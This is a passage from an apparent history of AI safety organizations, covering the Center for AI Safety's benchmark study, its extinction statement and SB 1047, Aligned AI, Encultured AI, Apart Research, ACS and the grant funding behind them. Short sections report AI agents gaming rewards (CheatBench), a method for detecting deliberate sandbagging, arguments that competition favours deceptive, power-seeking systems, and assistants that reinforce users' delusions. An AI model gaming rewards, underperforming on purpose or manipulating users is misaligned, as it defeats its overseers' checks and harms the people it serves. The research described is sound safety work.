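Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a $1.4 million grant, mostly for the philosophy fellowship. The fellowship produced two books and a special issue of a journal as well as the papers. According to the center's *CAIS Field Building*, it later offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks in a contest called SafeBench, with three planned prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

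These numbers show that researchers will work on safety problems when given tools and money, but not whether those problems were the right ones. The center's own researchers examined that question in 2024.

### Testing the safety tests

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether scores on safety benchmarks improve anyway as models become more capable. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the researchers called safetywashing.

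They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and found the combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation, because a model that does well on one such test usually does well on the others.

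Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and compared the rankings. They used Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose, in an invented example, that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 by safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. If the safety ranks were 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, it would be −30 percent.

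For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2 percent |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 percent |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 percent |
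| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2 percent |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4 percent |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −49.9 percent |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 percent |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 percent |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability, including Hendrycks's own earlier benchmark, ETHICS. MACHIAVELLI, which the center helped create in 2023, tracked it less closely. A model plays text adventure games by choosing its character's actions, and 13 measures record conduct such as deception and the pursuit of power. Ren and colleagues suggested that ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it tends to do. A model can get better at knowing what is right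 without behaving better. However, rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores, and the models' MACHIAVELLI scores did not differ much.

The study's clearest example concerns calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Let c be the model's confidence and p the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. The common Brier score, where lower is better, is the average of

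(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term measures calibration, while the second rewards accuracy. A model that is always 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first term alone. A small change in a benchmark's design can therefore remove most of the confusion between calibration and accuracy.

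Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. This takes little work and would expose many empty claims. But as they acknowledged, a benchmark can have a low correlation and still be bad. A property can also be important even if its benchmark correlates strongly with capability. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, and a correlation across finished models cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of that spending.

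The method also fails to account for the purpose of some research. Scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had a 77.7 percent correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues counted this against research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. But GPQA's creators wanted to test whether people could get the truth from such a system. That depends on how well people judge with the system's help, which the model's own score does not measure.

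Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Their data cannot support this, because they left out areas without well-established tests, such as transparency and anomaly detection, and ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge had no benchmark to include. They did show that researchers often guess wrongly about which benchmarks are independent of capability.

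### One sentence about extinction

In 2023 Hendrycks began to publicly defend the fear he had left out of his academic writing. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argued that as AI improves, companies will have to hand it more decisions to keep up with their competitors. A company that tells its system not to break the law may face a less scrupulous rival that tells its system not to get caught. Hendrycks expected the less constrained systems to usually win, so that deception and the pursuit of power would spread without anyone choosing them. The argument is weakest where customers or regulators can detect and punish bad conduct, because competition then favors honest systems.

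On 30 May the center published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the center's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, more than 700 leading researchers and public figures have now signed.

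Politicians noticed the statement. According to the center's review, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was "looking very carefully" at the matter, and the president of the European Commission read out the whole sentence in her annual address. The center claimed that the statement had made extinction from AI an acceptable subject for public debate. The idea became harder to dismiss as a fringe belief once the people building the technology had signed, though Hinton's resignation from Google that month and the success of ChatGPT also drew attention to it.

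Scharfenberg reported that many technology and policy experts considered an AI apocalypse science fiction. Others objected on political grounds, as sceptics still do. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes their concern that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms and may lead to rules that favor the largest companies. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers centralized control of AI the biggest danger, because people will receive nearly all their information through AI.

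Hendrycks replied in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war supports his point, since governments work on both without ignoring everyday crime or disease. The worry about large companies is harder to answer because the statement proposes no policy. The statement was short enough for people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign, but signing it did not commit them to any action.

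When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said in a post that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" but keep building AI because they are in a race or have not taken the danger to heart. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reports that the post had more than 170 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax.

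Hendrycks's forecasts have been too early. In mid-2023 he told Scharfenberg it was plausible that AI would be able to hack and to build a biological weapon within a year, and that within two years it could be too powerful to pull back. No such loss of control had happened by mid-2025, though AI systems did break into real companies during tests in 2026.

### California's SB 1047

Because American charities may do only limited lobbying, a sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, handles political campaigns. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that Hendrycks helped write. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

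The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. In Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025), Hendrycks blames pressure from Silicon Valley and describes the fight as one between public safety and corporate power. Companies did lobby hard, but Newsom's objection has some merit. Training cost is easy to measure, and a rule based on it spares small firms, but cost is only a rough guide to danger. In September 2025 Newsom signed a less sweeping law, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

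Hendrycks also advises xAI for $1 a year and the data firm Scale AI for $12. He therefore has little financial reason to protect them, but an adviser may still be less critical of a company that listens to him. In October 2025 he told an audience that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, takes safety "much more seriously" than his peers, citing Musk's support for SB 1047. Nine months later, xAI's Grok 4.5 came last in FAR AI's ranking of four models' safeguards. Musk's support for regulation is therefore poor evidence about the safety of his company's products. Hendrycks did report that, after Grok made antisemitic remarks, xAI added checks and delays before updates.

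In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's founder. They compared the AI race between countries to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. They argued that if one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that this threat might deter every country from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. For it to work, rivals must notice a dangerous project in time and be able to damage it without starting a war.

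### The center in 2026

The center still combines research, teaching and advocacy. Its home page lists an introductory course with the education company Coursera, a broader course on AI safety, ethics and society, and a three-month fellowship on AI's effects on society. The center also publishes a newsletter for nontechnical readers roughly every two weeks. Its *Archive* lists the 86th issue on 24 November, with a lead story on accusations that Anthropic was reckless as it went public.

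The center's recent research covers much more than the four areas of 2021. *CheatBench*, published in September 2026, measures how often AI agents game their rewards, which fits the center's original plan. Other projects test whether training can make models less politically manipulative and try to measure something like pleasure and pain in AI systems.

The Remote Labor Index, which the center published in October 2025 with researchers from Scale AI, measures how much paid remote work AI can do. It tests capability, so developers who compete to raise the score will make their models more capable. Ren and colleagues had named informing policy as a second purpose of benchmarks, and governments do need to know how quickly AI can replace workers. But publishing this information for governments also gives developers a target.

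## Smaller organizations of 2021 and 2022 and what became of them

Many smaller groups started in the same two years, usually with a handful of staff and one main idea. Four are documented well enough to trace. Aligned AI, in Oxford, tried to build a business on a method for clarifying a system's goals. Encultured AI planned to test AI systems in a video game, Apart Research ran weekend research contests, and the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague studied what happens when many people and AI systems interact.

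### Aligned AI and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, founded Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman. It launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, according to the EA Forum reference page *Aligned AI*. When a reader asked why it was not a charity, Gorman recalled that she would ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the systems people build. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in, and she would ask about everybody else. They started the company to reach those other developers. Gorman also hoped to attract people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs and donate their earnings.

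Armstrong thought most of the alignment problem was concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those where the system learned it. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, an online explainer, illustrates this with a program that learns to tell lions from huskies. In the training photographs, every lion is in a desert. If every husky is in snow, a program that uses only the background and one that uses the animal will both label every photograph correctly. The first program would label a husky in a desert "lion", while the second would label it "husky".

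Most training methods produce one program and leave its designers to discover later what it learned. Aligned AI wanted to produce both and then choose between them. The labels cannot separate the two readings, but new photographs without labels can reveal that animal and background sometimes come apart. One published technique of this kind trains several classifiers to match the labels, then penalizes them for giving related answers on the new photographs. It measures how related two sets of answers A and B are by their mutual information,

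I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is how often the classifiers give answers a and b together. Suppose the new photographs show lions and huskies in deserts and snow, in all four combinations equally often. Two classifiers that both look at the background always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one looks at the background and the other at the animal, it is 0, so the penalty favours the pair with different readings.

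In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong said that working on images had taught him how much depends on the unlabelled data. If every training picture shows a zero above a zero or a one above a one, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use any curve of either digit. The top and bottom digits are the two useful readings if the new pictures mix them, but the useful readings are different if the new pictures mix left and right halves of digits.

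A person can then say which reading is right, but Armstrong called this a "stopgap" for current systems. He thought getting the right reading onto the list was harder. For example, an AI trained on videos of happy people might aim to produce more such videos. He thought most of the problem would be solved if the list also included the possibility that the AI's designers wanted actual people to be happy.

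The AI could then compromise between the readings. Armstrong suggested adding up the logarithms of the scores a plan gets under each one. In an invented example, one plan scores 100 for videos and 1 for people, while another scores 50 for both. A system that maximized the average would choose the first plan, by 50.5 to 50, and fill the world with videos. The logarithms add up to about 4.6 for the first plan and 7.8 for the second, so a system that maximized their sum would choose the balanced plan.

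AXRP's Daniel Filan objected that some readings leave no room for compromise. For example, he might want his bank balance to be high, or he might want it to be high only until the public record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both readings fit everything he has done so far, but they call for opposite actions once the record reaches that length. Armstrong replied that nothing in people's behaviour or stated wishes suggests such reversals, so a system should give them little weight. He was willing to write that rule in by hand and test it, and he admitted that his compromise was a placeholder. His answer is reasonable for bank balances, but it relies on people recognizing which readings are absurd, which they may be unable to do for a system that represents the world in unfamiliar terms.

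One reader who commented on Armstrong's *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) was also sceptical of the company itself. He wrote that he would have supported a business built on some good ideas, but that Armstrong seemed to be claiming to know how to align AI by a method people had disputed for years. He asked what was different this time.

### The CoinRun result

Aligned AI's main evidence came in September 2023 from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts on the left, avoids monsters and lava, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, described a program trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. They called this goal misgeneralization, because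 the program's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported that Aligned AI's method, ACE, had solved the problem. They trained a program in the usual way, then had it explore 50 levels without rewards, with the coin in random places, and saved the images it saw in the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two possible goals, reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin. The program then practised in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of when it had reached the coin. A more cautious version pursued the average of both goals without asking a person to choose.

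| Program | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves, always towards the right | 55.50 percent |
| Ordinary training | 59.13 percent |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42 percent |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70 percent |

Armstrong and colleagues described the last result as a more than fourfold improvement. They measured gains against the score of the random program, which often picks up the coin by accident. Ordinary training gained 3.63 percentage points over that score, and ACE gained 16.20. The program trained with ACE got the coin in 72 percent of the levels, compared with 59 percent for ordinary training.

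The improvement was probably real. With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels would shift a score by only about 0.2 points. The extra practice is also unlikely to explain it, since 100,000 steps is 0.05% of the original training. And in one level where the ordinary program jumped uselessly against the wall, the ACE program turned back for the coin.

But other researchers could not check much of this, because ACE is proprietary and the paper does not explain how it finds the two goals. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, even though programs trained in the same way can turn out differently. A researcher who worked on the 2022 study confirmed that the scoring method was reasonable, though different from the study's own, but did not reproduce the result. The headline of Kahn's (2023) Fortune article, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough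 in AI*, rightly presented the breakthrough as the company's claim.

The company also worked on nearer-term problems. According to a press release in Silicon Canals, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, it released an early open-source program for spotting attempts to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, and won a prize in 2023 for tools that measure and reduce gender bias in language models. In early 2025, in what appears to be their latest dated work together, Armstrong and Gorman wrote about why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely. An undated profile, EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, describes Gorman as chief executive, so the company may still be active, but there is no clear public evidence of activity from 2026.

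### Encultured AI's video game

Andrew Critch and Nick Hay announced Encultured AI in August 2022. Critch, a mathematician and former MIRI researcher who also worked at CHAI, dates its founding to 2021. He worried most about a future in which several groups have comparably powerful AI. Each group might want more time to check its system but cut corners for fear that another would deploy first.

Encultured's founders planned a multiplayer online game in which AI systems would play alongside people. *What is Encultured's research agenda?*, an online explainer, describes the planned test, which an aligned AI should pass by joining the game without spoiling it for everyone or taking over its world, even if it could. A system that fails this test in a game should not have the same freedom outside it. Critch and Hay also thought that some human values are simple enough for genes to encode and for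 other mammals to share. In their view, these values included emotional rules for managing boundaries between individuals, such as those behind play, fear and care for the young. Researchers could test whether a system respects such boundaries without first writing down everything people value.

A game works well as a test in some ways, because mistakes do little harm, people react in ways that no fixed list of questions can anticipate, and researchers can repeat a situation many times. But passing shows less than failing, because a capable system might recognize the game and behave better there than elsewhere. Players also happily do things to one another in games, such as robbery, that they would not accept in life.

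The plan also needed a game that people wanted to play. One reader asked how Encultured AI would compete while trying to give players something other than what they wanted, and whether a popular game would lead players to fund the development of faster computer hardware. The company's founders did not claim that it could save the world by itself, and wrote that moving humanity onto a safe path would take "more control than we're aiming to have".

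Encultured seems never to have released the game. Sailor Sega Saturn, a forum user who looked for it, found only a passage on the company's blog about having considered healthcare "as a likely next step for us after gaming". The company wrote there that its aim had always been research on how people and AI interact, with benefits well beyond entertainment. This makes the move to healthcare sound more natural than it was, because patients and doctors do not form the shared world that was the point of the original test. At the end of 2024, LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* still described the main strategy as building a platform for safety experiments.

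The company stayed open. An April 2026 copy of Critch's website, in Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, lists him as chief executive of "Encultured AI / HealthcareAgents / theMultiplicity.ai" from 2021 to the present. The first two names fit the move from games to healthcare.

### Apart Research's weekend contests

Esben Kran, a Danish entrepreneur who had co-founded a game studio, started the nonprofit Apart Research to bring new people into AI safety research quickly. Its earliest posts date from September 2022, when it announced a contest on investigating language models from the outside. That November it began a series called Alignment Jams.

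*Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, an invitation from 2023, explains the format. Over one weekend, teams of one to five people of any skill level complete a small project, in person or online, and submit a report. Specialists then review some of the reports. Apart later added a fellowship in which promising teams continue their work with mentoring and publication support. Refine, Conjecture's incubator, had looked for people who would produce new agendas within months, whereas Apart asked for much less at first and selected people after seeing their work.

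Contests were fairly cheap. Open Philanthropy gave $130,050 for four, or about $32,500 each. *Six-month support for a Program Manager to organize and execute international AI*, a later Manifund funding request, reports that 13 contests had drawn more than 900 participants and produced 168 projects. If no team had more than five members, those projects account for at most 840 people, so more than 60 participants finished nothing. The number may have been much higher, since many teams were probably smaller.

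A few projects reached a wider audience. LessWrong's *Apart Research* page lists *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, in which Joseph Miller and Clement Neo studied how a language model chooses between "a" and "an" when the choice depends on a word it has not yet written. They found a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that strongly pushes the model towards "an". This question was much smaller than the one Redwood studied with its circuit of 26 attention heads, and better suited to a short project.

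In a later fundraising appeal, Apart Research counted 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at more than 20 organizations. It also named alumni who had founded organizations, including Cameron Tice of Geodesic Research. These figures show that some participants went on to serious work, but not how many would have done so anyway, since people who enter a research contest in their free time are already unusually motivated.

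Apart Research was still active in 2026. Its *Apart Sprints* lists winning projects dated March of that year. One concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The project adds random noise to the model's parameters and measures its score. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a higher score suggests that the noise has disrupted deliberate underperformance.

### The Alignment of Complex Systems group

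Jan Kulveit founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague after leaving the Future of Humanity Institute, and announced it in mid-2022 with the computer scientist Tomáš Gavenčiak. He wanted academic colleagues in physics, biology and other fields. A nonprofit alongside the university group let ACS pay competitive salaries.

Kulveit thought most alignment research oversimplified the problem by imagining one person and one AI. There are also boundaries between companies and their customers, companies and governments, and different AI systems. The group expected the problems at these boundaries to affect one another. For example, a very persuasive AI might serve its user faithfully and still damage a country's politics.

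Even one person's wishes may conflict. Suppose three parts of a person's mind rank options A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so an instruction to do what the person wants has no clear meaning. The easiest way for an AI to follow it might be to make the person more consistent, which Kulveit considered dangerous. ACS's most ambitious project was a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as a company and its staff. Game theory describes interactions between players on the same level, and ACS wanted an equivalent for the relation between a whole and its parts.

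MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong problem. He argued that the boundary between developers and a single powerful AI is far harder and deadlier than any other, and that skill at politics or cooperation does not transfer to it. Kulveit replied that they disagreed about how AI would develop. If one system suddenly becomes much stronger than everything else, Yudkowsky is right that little else matters. But if many systems improve gradually, none can impose a solution on the rest, and how they deal with people and one another becomes part of the alignment problem. By late 2026, several companies had models of similar strength, which fits Kulveit's picture so far but does not rule out a sudden jump later.

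The group's theoretical work progressed slowly. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit called the theory "a bit of a moonshot project" and said the group was slightly overstretched. It had added experiments in which language models negotiate with each other, such as a buyer's AI bargaining with a car dealer's AI. Developers train models to be helpful and follow instructions, but a buyer does not want an agent that obeys when the dealer's AI tells it to accept an amazing deal. The group could run such experiments through AI companies' ordinary paid services, without training a model or examining its internals.

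Two lines of work from 2025 became better known. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and his coauthors published in January, argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and each step may look sensible to those who take it. In August, Kulveit published a study in the journal PNAS in which language models chose between descriptions of products, academic papers and films. They consistently preferred descriptions written by language models to those written by people. To check whether this was a bias or the machine-written descriptions were simply better, the researchers also asked a small group of people, whose preference for those descriptions was weaker.

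*ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, October 2025) advertised research posts in Prague, London and the San Francisco Bay Area at $80,000 to $300,000 a year. The posts covered gradual disempowerment, the psychology and social behaviour of language models, and machine learning experiments. Kulveit warned applicants that some of these topics give researchers little feedback on whether they are right.

ACS took part in a more direct test with Anthropic and the University of Toronto, published in early 2026. The researchers looked for conversations in which an AI assistant might weaken a user's judgement, for example by confirming the user's belief that others were persecuting them, or by writing personal messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Such conversations had become more common over time, and users rated them more highly than other conversations, so training on users' approval could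 encourage them.

### Outcomes

| Organization | Founding thesis | Latest evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | A system should list the possible meanings of its goal before acting on one | Post by its founders, early 2025 | Unclear, possibly dormant |
| Encultured AI | A game shared with people is a safe place to test AI | Critch's website, April 2026 | Changed purpose, to healthcare |
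| Apart Research | Short contests can find and train new researchers | Contest page, March 2026 | Continuing |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | Alignment involves many people and AI systems at once | Joint study, early 2026 | Continuing, with more experiments and less theory |

None of the four is known to have closed, but that is weak evidence of how often small alignment groups survive. An organization that three people started in 2022 and abandoned after six months may have left only a grant listing and a dead website. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 such groups began and 10 still exist, and that usable records remain for nine of the survivors but only two of the groups that closed. Anyone relying on those records would find 11 groups and conclude that 82 percent had survived.

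The sample also favours founders who were already known in the field or who wrote often on its forums, and it leaves out people who worked together without naming an organization. Shimi described Refine's failure, but few founders do this, which makes other failures harder to study.

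## Who paid for the new organizations and what the collapse of FTX changed

Anthropic and Conjecture raised money from investors, but the nonprofits relied on grants, mostly funded by a few people who had made fortunes in technology. Open Philanthropy gave the most. It mainly distributed the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose own foundation is Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), founded in 2019, organized donations by Jaan Tallinn. For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund looked likely to outspend them both.

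Funders publish little about each grant. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, for example, gives the amount, the period and a few sentences of description. The table lists grants from 2021 to 2023 whose funder and amount are known. Other grants probably exist, so the totals are minimum figures.

| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $9.42 million in four grants |
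| Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy | August 2022 | $10.7 million over 18 months |
| Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $5.3 million |
| Redwood Research | SFF | By mid-2022 | $1.27 million |
| Redwood Research | FTX Future Fund | 2022 | $6.6 million, never paid |
| Alignment Research Center | Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $265,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $1.25 million over two years |
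| Alignment Research Center | FTX Foundation | 2022 | $1.25 million, which ARC decided to return |
| Center for AI Safety | FTX | May to September 2022 | $6.5 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $5.16 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $1.43 million for philosophers and prizes |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $4.03 million |
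| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | October 2023 | $1.87 million |
| FAR AI | Open Philanthropy | December 2022 | $625,000 |
| FAR AI | Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $166,500 for a workshop |

Open Philanthropy's grants in this table add up to about $40 million, and Redwood received 63 percent of that. About a third of Redwood's first $20 million went to Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood ran for itself and other groups.

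Support for the Center for AI Safety grew quickly and then stopped. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records the first large award, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another, made five months later. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* describes the last award as enough for about a year of operations but gives no reason for the exit.

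FAR AI started smaller. According to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, later grants included $2.4 million in 2024 for projects that Ethan Perez would mentor. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* also lists three general grants from 2023 that total about $3.6 million and may have come from SFF.

### How a new group could receive millions

Open Philanthropy usually found grantees through its own research instead of waiting for applications. A staff member called the grant investigator studied an organization and made the case for funding it. Nick Beckstead did this for Redwood's 2021 grants.

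Redwood had almost no results to show. But Open Philanthropy had long argued for "hits-based giving", which accepts that most grants may achieve little if a few achieve a great deal. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $10 million each. If nine produce nothing and one produces research worth $300 million, the research is worth three times what the funder spent. A funder that waited for proof would miss the one success, or fund it only after it no longer needed help.

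Venture capitalists reason in the same way, but they eventually learn which companies succeeded. Nobody can yet measure how much an alignment project has reduced the risk from AI, so grantmakers have to rely on experts' judgement. Christiano, Cotra and Soares all endorsed Redwood when it launched. Christiano thought it had a good chance of significantly increasing the amount of useful applied alignment work over the next five to ten years. But he sat on Redwood's board, and Cotra worked for its main funder. The field was so small that most qualified referees had some connection to the applicant.

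Open Philanthropy had been more cautious with universities. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* describes a grant of $5.56 million over five years to launch CHAI, mainly to help establish AI safety as an academic field. That was about $1.1 million a year, and Redwood received more than eight times that annual amount in 2021. A Stanford group received $1.5 million for alignment research that year, according to Open Philanthropy.

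SFF uses a panel of part-time recommenders. Each one estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to every applicant, given what the applicant already has. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give away small amounts, each time to the applicant for whom they value the next dollar most. Suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar, anything beyond that at 4, and every dollar for group B at 7. The recommender's first $100,000 goes to A and the next $100,000 to B. The donor sees the results and makes the final decision.

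This method lets one enthusiastic recommender get money to an unusual project that a majority would reject, but it does not give anyone more time to investigate. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes that he spent well beyond the required hours as a recommender and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on heuristics. He had struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support.

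### The rise and fall of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in February 2022, led by Beckstead, who had left Open Philanthropy to run it. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It also gave outside people budgets to fund projects they liked. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

The Future Fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking billions of dollars from customers.

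Redwood never received its $6.6 million. Groups that had already been paid risked having to return the money, because American bankruptcy law can let an estate recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed. The company receives nothing of equal value for a gift, so a charity may face a claim even if it knew nothing of the fraud and has spent the money.

ARC announced, without waiting for a claim, that it would return its $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. Open Philanthropy awarded ARC the same amount in the month of the collapse. This may have been a replacement, but Good Ventures describes it only as a continuation of earlier support.

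The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX. In October 2023 the FTX estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to demand records about the money, and said the center had declined to account for it voluntarily. The estate was investigating a possible claim and had not yet sued. It is unclear how much the center eventually returned. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to return all of the nearly $27 million it had received from FTX in 2022.

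FTX's most valuable connection to AI safety was its stake in Anthropic, which it bought for $500 million in 2022. The FTX estate sold about two thirds of the shares in March 2024 for $884 million, with an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government as the largest buyer, and sold the rest within months for about $450 million. The profit was far more than the Future Fund ever gave away, but the proceeds of more than $1.3 billion went to creditors rather than to safety research.

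The collapse also affected groups that had never taken FTX's money. Moskovitz's fortune had shrunk that year as the share price of Facebook's parent company fell, and Open Philanthropy announced that it would raise its standard for grants aimed at the long-term future. It also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, and reviewing them took up much of its small staff's time. Redwood still had the support of its original funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave it another $5.3 million in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki.

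### What Redwood's research cost

Redwood's anonymous critics thought it had produced too little for its budget. They counted just over $21 million in funding, of which about $14 million was for Redwood's own work and the rest for Constellation. They compared Redwood with two academic groups. The last column below divides the critics' funding figures by their staff figures, treating Redwood's $14 million as two years of funding.

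| Group | Funding a year | Research staff | Funding per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, without Constellation | About $7 million | 6 to 15 | $470,000 to $1.2 million |
| CHAI | About $3 million | 24 | $125,000 |
| Steinhardt's group at Berkeley | About $370,000, from one grant | 10 | $37,000 |

The critics wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times CHAI's funding but not 3.5 times its output. The funding figure includes money for Constellation, which also served other organizations. Without that money, Redwood had about 2.3 times CHAI's funding.

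The figures per researcher also make the difference look larger than it was. The critics acknowledged that only about half of CHAI's researchers worked on existential risk, and dividing the whole budget among that half gives $250,000 each. Steinhardt's figure is much too low because it includes only one grant. Universities also pay professors and support some students from other sources. Redwood may not have spent everything it received.

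Pay explains some of the remaining gap. According to the critics, a junior or mid-level engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for a doctoral student at Berkeley and $200,000 to $500,000 for someone comparable in industry. But ten researchers at $200,000 each would cost only $2 million a year. The critics estimated that 25 to 30 percent of Redwood's spending went on expanding projects, such as the REMIX programme, before it was confident in its research plan. They thought it could have produced as much with $4 million to $8 million over two years.

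Thomas replied that most of Redwood's expected value came from futures where it produced more research per dollar than it had so far. This is a normal argument for a young organization, but it can be used to excuse any early result. One commenter pointed out that venture capitalists also bet on the future and usually start with less, perhaps $2 million for the first year or two and $10 million after that. Another objected that some of the examples came from years when investors had less money to spend.

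Neel Nanda, then an independent interpretability researcher, thought that if Redwood had not existed, Open Philanthropy would not have given much more to other groups, because it lacked the time to find and judge them. Dividing Redwood's last million dollars among other laboratories might have been better, but nobody had been choosing between those options.

Steinhardt answered that Redwood had also taken up grantmakers' time, probably more than most grantees. He was glad that Redwood existed and thought its research was promising. But Open Philanthropy had failed to fund some academics he considered obvious choices, and he blamed a bias against academia. He thought undervaluing these academics was the larger error, though Open Philanthropy should perhaps also have been more critical of the last million dollars it gave Redwood.

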